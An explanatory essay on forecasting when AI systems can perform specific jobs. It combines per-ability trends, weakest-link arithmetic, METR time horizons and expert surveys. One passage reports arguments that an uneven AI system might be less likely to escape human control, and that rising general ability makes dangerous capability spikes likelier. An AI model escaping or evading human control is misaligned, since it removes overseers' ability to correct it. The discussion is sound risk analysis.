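A capability index has a single trend, so extrapolating it gives one date for reaching each level. But jobs differ in the abilities they require, and AI systems may acquire some of those abilities years before others. A forecaster can instead fit a separate trend to each ability and combine the trends according to what the job requires. The rule for combining them can affect the forecast as much as the trends do.

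### Averages and weakest links

Suppose a job requires both coding and planning at level 100. Coding is now at 94 and planning at 76, and each improves by one point a month. Coding will reach 100 in month 6 and planning in month 24. Their average, now 85, will reach 100 in month 15, but planning will still be nine points short, so the job won't become possible until month 24. A task that needs only coding at level 100 will become possible in month 6, nine months before the average reaches 100.

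A forecaster could still use the average to predict when the job will become possible, by working out that this happens when the average reaches 109. The Epoch Capabilities Index similarly estimates a benchmark's difficulty from past results. Forecasting from the average works only while the gap between the two abilities stays the same. If coding speeds up to two points a month and planning doesn't, the average will reach 109 in month 16, but the job won't be possible until month 24.

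Success rates combine in a similar way. Suppose a job has three steps with success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, and a failure at any step ruins the result. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the job is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.34

The average success rate of the steps is 75%, more than twice the chance of completing the job. Raising the best step from 95% to 99% increases that chance to only 36%, while raising the worst from 40% to 60% increases it to 51%. On the S-shaped curve L used in earlier sections, the first change takes about twice as much extra ability as the second. A developer could therefore make the larger advance and see almost no improvement in the job's success rate.

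The chance of completing the job also depends on whether failures at different steps are independent. It can be as high as 40% if the failures tend to happen on the same attempts, and it is 25% if they never do.

### When a tool or a person can fill the gap

A weak step delays a job only if nothing else can do that step. If a person takes over the step with the 40% success rate and succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds 81% of the time. How much work this saves depends on how long the step takes. If the job used to take a person ten hours and the weak step took two of them, the person can now do up to five times as many jobs. If the weak step took eight hours, the gain is at most 25%. Checking the AI's work reduces the gain in both cases.

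People already fill gaps in agents' abilities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found that more than half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Forecasters should therefore predict an earlier date for agents being useful on such tasks than for agents completing them alone.

Repeated attempts can also help if someone can recognise a correct result. Three independent tries at the weakest step would raise its success rate from 40% to 78%, and the job's to 67%. But attempts are often not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent based on GPT-5 attempting tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest,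 so more attempts would help only with that last group.

In some cases, a better tool can make up for a model's weak ability. In OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. Software that let the model select a button by name might prevent many of those failures without any improvement in reasoning. Poor judgement is harder to work around, because a person may have to follow the whole job to notice a bad decision.

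Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems will mostly complement workers, who can supply the missing abilities. A more even system might have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than people, then replace them quickly. This is a hypothesis, and it may have an exception based on the arithmetic above. Even a very uneven system could reduce employment if one worker who fills its gaps can do the work of five, unless demand for the work grows.

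### Time horizons in different domains

To use separate trends, forecasters need to know how far apart abilities are and how quickly each one improves. METR's time horizon offers one way to measure both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the idea to nine existing benchmarks and to data on self-driving cars. For the benchmarks, it uses a formula that, ignoring lucky guesses, is

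P(success) = L(β × log₂(h/t))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

These were the results in mid-2025:

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
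| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

The levels are now out of date, but the comparison shows how to convert a ratio between horizons into a delay. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, because 2^5.6 is about 50. If the horizon doubles every four months, the delay is about 23 months, which agrees with METR's estimate of roughly two years. If it doubles only every 20 months, the same ratio means a delay of more than nine years.

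The similar rates in the first two rows partly support using a single trend with a fixed delay for each ability, but self-driving doesn't fit that approach. METR had few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether lagging abilities usually catch up or stagnate. It expects that when AI automates AI research or the wider economy will depend on the last skills to be automated. None of the benchmarks covered most of the skills needed for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

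#### How reliable are the trends?

Time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are 3.5 doublings apart, or 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every four months, an error that large would move a forecast date by about five months.

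However, equal increases in the horizon may not require equal increases in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with the logarithm of task time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer-use tasks had a similar flat stretch, models could catch up quickly at first and then slow down, but the reanalysis covers only software tasks.

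Length is the wrong measure for some abilities. On one test of video understanding, GPT-4o scored only ten points lower on the longest videos, which lasted an hour, than on the shortest. METR recommends reporting the percentage of correct answers in such cases. A forecaster may therefore have to combine an ability measured in minutes with one measured in percentages. This is easier after converting both into the chance of completing the relevant step of the job.

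### Success rates on real work

Benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Work inside a company often has neither, so forecasts based on benchmarks may give dates that are too early, even for the domain the benchmarks cover.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well the company's coding agents do on its own research. The company estimates that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. But Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, agents would complete it unaided about 20% of the time, even though the average of the two success rates is 52%. A capability profile that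 grouped both kinds of task under "software" would hide the bottleneck in writing inference code.

The agents also improved quickly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these rates of success without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference-code tasks. If researchers increase the share of monitoring tasks from 30% to 60%, the overall success rate rises from 41% to 57%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind of task. A forecast for one ability should hold the mix of tasks fixed.

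The table also suggests that reliable performance is improving more slowly than occasional success. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical of the two ranges, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% estimates are very rough because they extrapolate far below the shortest tasks in the table, but they agree with other evidence. Naam (2026) found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks.

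Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the pace METR found on software tasks. Some of this difference could come from converting the Epoch index into time horizons, which is unreliable for the strongest models. But the conversion probably doesn't explain all of it, because OpenAI also found that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original tests.

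#### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance work gives a broader picture than research inside an AI company. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It gives agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

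Such a rapid rise doesn't require an equally sudden change in the underlying abilities. Suppose every project requires five independent steps and an agent has the same success rate on each. If that rate rises from 48% to 84%, the success rate for whole projects rises from 2.5% to 42%. Work with many necessary steps can therefore look almost impossible for a long time and then improve quickly. A forecaster who extended the early whole-project results in a straight line would have expected much slower progress than one who tracked the success rate on each step.

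The result also limits how pessimistic a weakest-link forecast should be. If every project had needed an ability that agents lacked completely, the score would have been zero. Anthropic's figure means that Claude Fable 5.2 had the abilities it needed for about two-fifths of the projects, but the total doesn't show whether the rest failed because of one common weakness or many different ones.

### Will the gaps widen or close?

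Forecasters who agree on today's profile can still disagree about its future shape.

#### Tracking the floor and the spikes

Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both a system's general *floor*, the basic level of ability it reaches across tasks, and the *spikes* where it does much better. In the earlier example, coding is at 109 in month 15 and planning is at 91. A forecast of the floor shows when a job that needs both becomes possible, but someone who tracked only the floor would miss any dangers that coding alone creates. Morris and colleagues give the example of a sudden improvement in finding software vulnerabilities, which could threaten power grids or banks before defenders are ready.

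They also argue that a rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely, because complex attacks require reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. A very uneven system might be less likely to escape human control, since it would need people for whatever it couldn't do. These are arguments, not findings. Dependence on people also offers less protection against misuse, because a malicious expert could supply the missing ability. For dangerous tasks, a forecaster should therefore estimate one date for the system alone and an earlier one for the system with a skilled person.

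The jaggedness index can't replace such forecasts, because it shows how spread out the abilities are but not which ones are high.

#### A widening gap

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their evaluation, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This shows that a gap exists, but a single round of results can't show that it is growing.

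*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations of public models on skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that require judgement. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Judgement is therefore improving, but these labels are too coarse to show whether it is improving more slowly than coding.

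Whether a gap is widening can also depend on how it is measured. Suppose the time horizons are 100 minutes for coding and 2 minutes for operating a computer, and both double every four months. After four months they are 200 and 4 minutes. The difference has grown from 98 minutes to 196, the ratio is still 50, and operating a computer is still about 23 months behind. The delay in months is the most useful of the three for predicting dates. Naam's comparison is better evidence of a widening gap than the rejected papers, because it shows a growing ratio between forecasts and real work. However, it covers only a few months at one company.

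#### Gaps that close as AI speeds up research

AI systems may instead help to remove their own weaknesses. Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to last, but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might learn whatever skills it lacked.

There is already evidence that AI is speeding up some research. According to The Rundown AI, the central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that models at the company were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that explanation in detail.

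Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress without extra computing power. Methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so this would take four to nine times as much labour. Because new ideas also become harder to find, she suggests about ten times as much, though she calls this figure very uncertain.

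For AI to make a researcher ten times as fast, it could leave at most 10% of the researcher's original work unchanged. If it made 80% of the work instantaneous and left the other 20% unchanged, the researcher would work only five times as fast. Either AI already speeds up much of the judgement in research, or judgement took up little of the time to begin with, or the true speed-up is less than tenfold.

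Faster research could narrow or widen the gaps between abilities. If it doubled the rate of progress in both coding and planning in the earlier example, they would reach the required level in months 3 and 12, and the delay between them would fall from 18 months to 9. If it doubled progress only in coding, planning would still reach that level in month 24, and the delay would grow to 21 months. METR measured progress on clearly defined tasks, where a larger speed-up is most likely, so its result fits both cases.

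### Why all-ability milestones get late dates

The effect of requiring every ability is visible in a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. One question defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Another question asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. These are the median answers:

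| Milestone | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Every mainly non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

Both groups put the milestones about twenty years apart. The later dates are conditional on the milestone happening this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the date by which experts give it an even chance would be later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

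Part of the delay follows from the word "every". Suppose ten abilities each have a median date of 2035, and the errors in those dates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five years. By 2035, each ability has a 50% chance of being ready, but the chance that all ten are ready depends on how the errors correlate:

| Correlation between errors | Chance that all ten are ready by 2035 | Median date for all ten |
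|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2042 or 2043 |
| 0.5 | 9% | about 2040 |
| 1 | 50% | 2035 |

The 9% comes from the same calculation that showed how few people fall below the median on ten faculties at once. Even if no ability looks slower than the others, a forecaster who is unsure when each will arrive should expect the last one several years after 2035.

This can't account for twenty years unless the forecasters are very uncertain or expect some occupations to lag far behind software. They may also expect AI to have trouble meeting the cost limit, and the question required most of the panel to agree that the milestone had been reached. But the forecasters may be too cautious. Both of their median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes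 for an early version of Claude Mythos.

A forecaster who expects AI to be able to do every occupation by 2050 can also expect it to affect some occupations much earlier. Morris and colleagues note that AI could replace workers in particular sectors, or transform society, well before it reached a high level at everything. Two forecasters who give dates twenty years apart may therefore agree about every trend and disagree only about which milestone matters.

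### A forecasting procedure

The forecaster starts by listing the steps in a specific job, the ability each step needs, and any tool or person that could replace it. The forecaster can then check the list against current results. Suppose the list has three steps with success rates of 95%, 90% and 40%. The system should then complete the job about 34% of the time. If it completes the job only 20% of the time, the list may be missing a fourth step with a success rate of about 58%, or one of the three steps may be harder as part of the job than when tested alone.

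The forecaster next estimates a trend for each ability, with a range for both its current level and its rate of improvement. When an ability has only a few results, the forecaster can reasonably start from the typical rate in similar domains and adjust it as more arrive. The forecaster should also keep the set of tasks fixed, so that a change in the mix doesn't look like progress.

The errors in these trends will partly move together. A shortage of chips could delay every ability, while a shortage of good training tasks might delay only planning. One way to represent this is

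error in an ability's date = shared error + error specific to that ability

To estimate the two parts, the forecaster can make forecasts as if from several past dates and check whether those for different abilities missed in the same direction. A strong general factor across models doesn't show whether forecast errors are shared, because it describes differences between models, not errors in predicting future ones. The arrival of reasoning models, for example, sped up progress on several measures but not on WeirdML. There will be few past periods to learn from, so it is worth trying several values for the correlation between errors.

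A computer can then draw thousands of possible futures from these ranges. In each future, a job that needs every ability becomes possible when the last one arrives, and a job that can use any one of them becomes possible when the first arrives. If success is a matter of degree, the computer multiplies the success rates of the steps and adjusts the result if their failures tend to coincide. The forecast probability for a given date is the share of futures in which the job is possible by then.

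The correlation between forecast errors matters most when several abilities have similar forecast dates. If coding and planning both have a median date of month 24, the chance that both are ready by then is 25% with independent errors and 33% with a correlation of 0.5. If coding instead has a median date of month 6, and each date has a standard deviation of six months, coding will almost certainly be ready by month 24, so the chance that both are ready is about 50% whatever the correlation.

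Finally, the forecaster records the probabilities before the results are known and scores them afterwards. A common method is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower scores are better. Suppose the three-step job succeeds in 34 of 100 attempts. Someone who multiplied the steps and forecast 34% each time would score 0.22, while someone who averaged them and forecast 75% would score 0.39.

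The forecaster should also score a forecast from a single capability index on the same events. Separate trends need more data and have more ways to go wrong, and extra dimensions have sometimes added little, as in Zhu's predictions. If separate trends don't predict new results better than the index, the forecaster should use the index for prediction and keep the separate trends to detect changes in the gaps between abilities.
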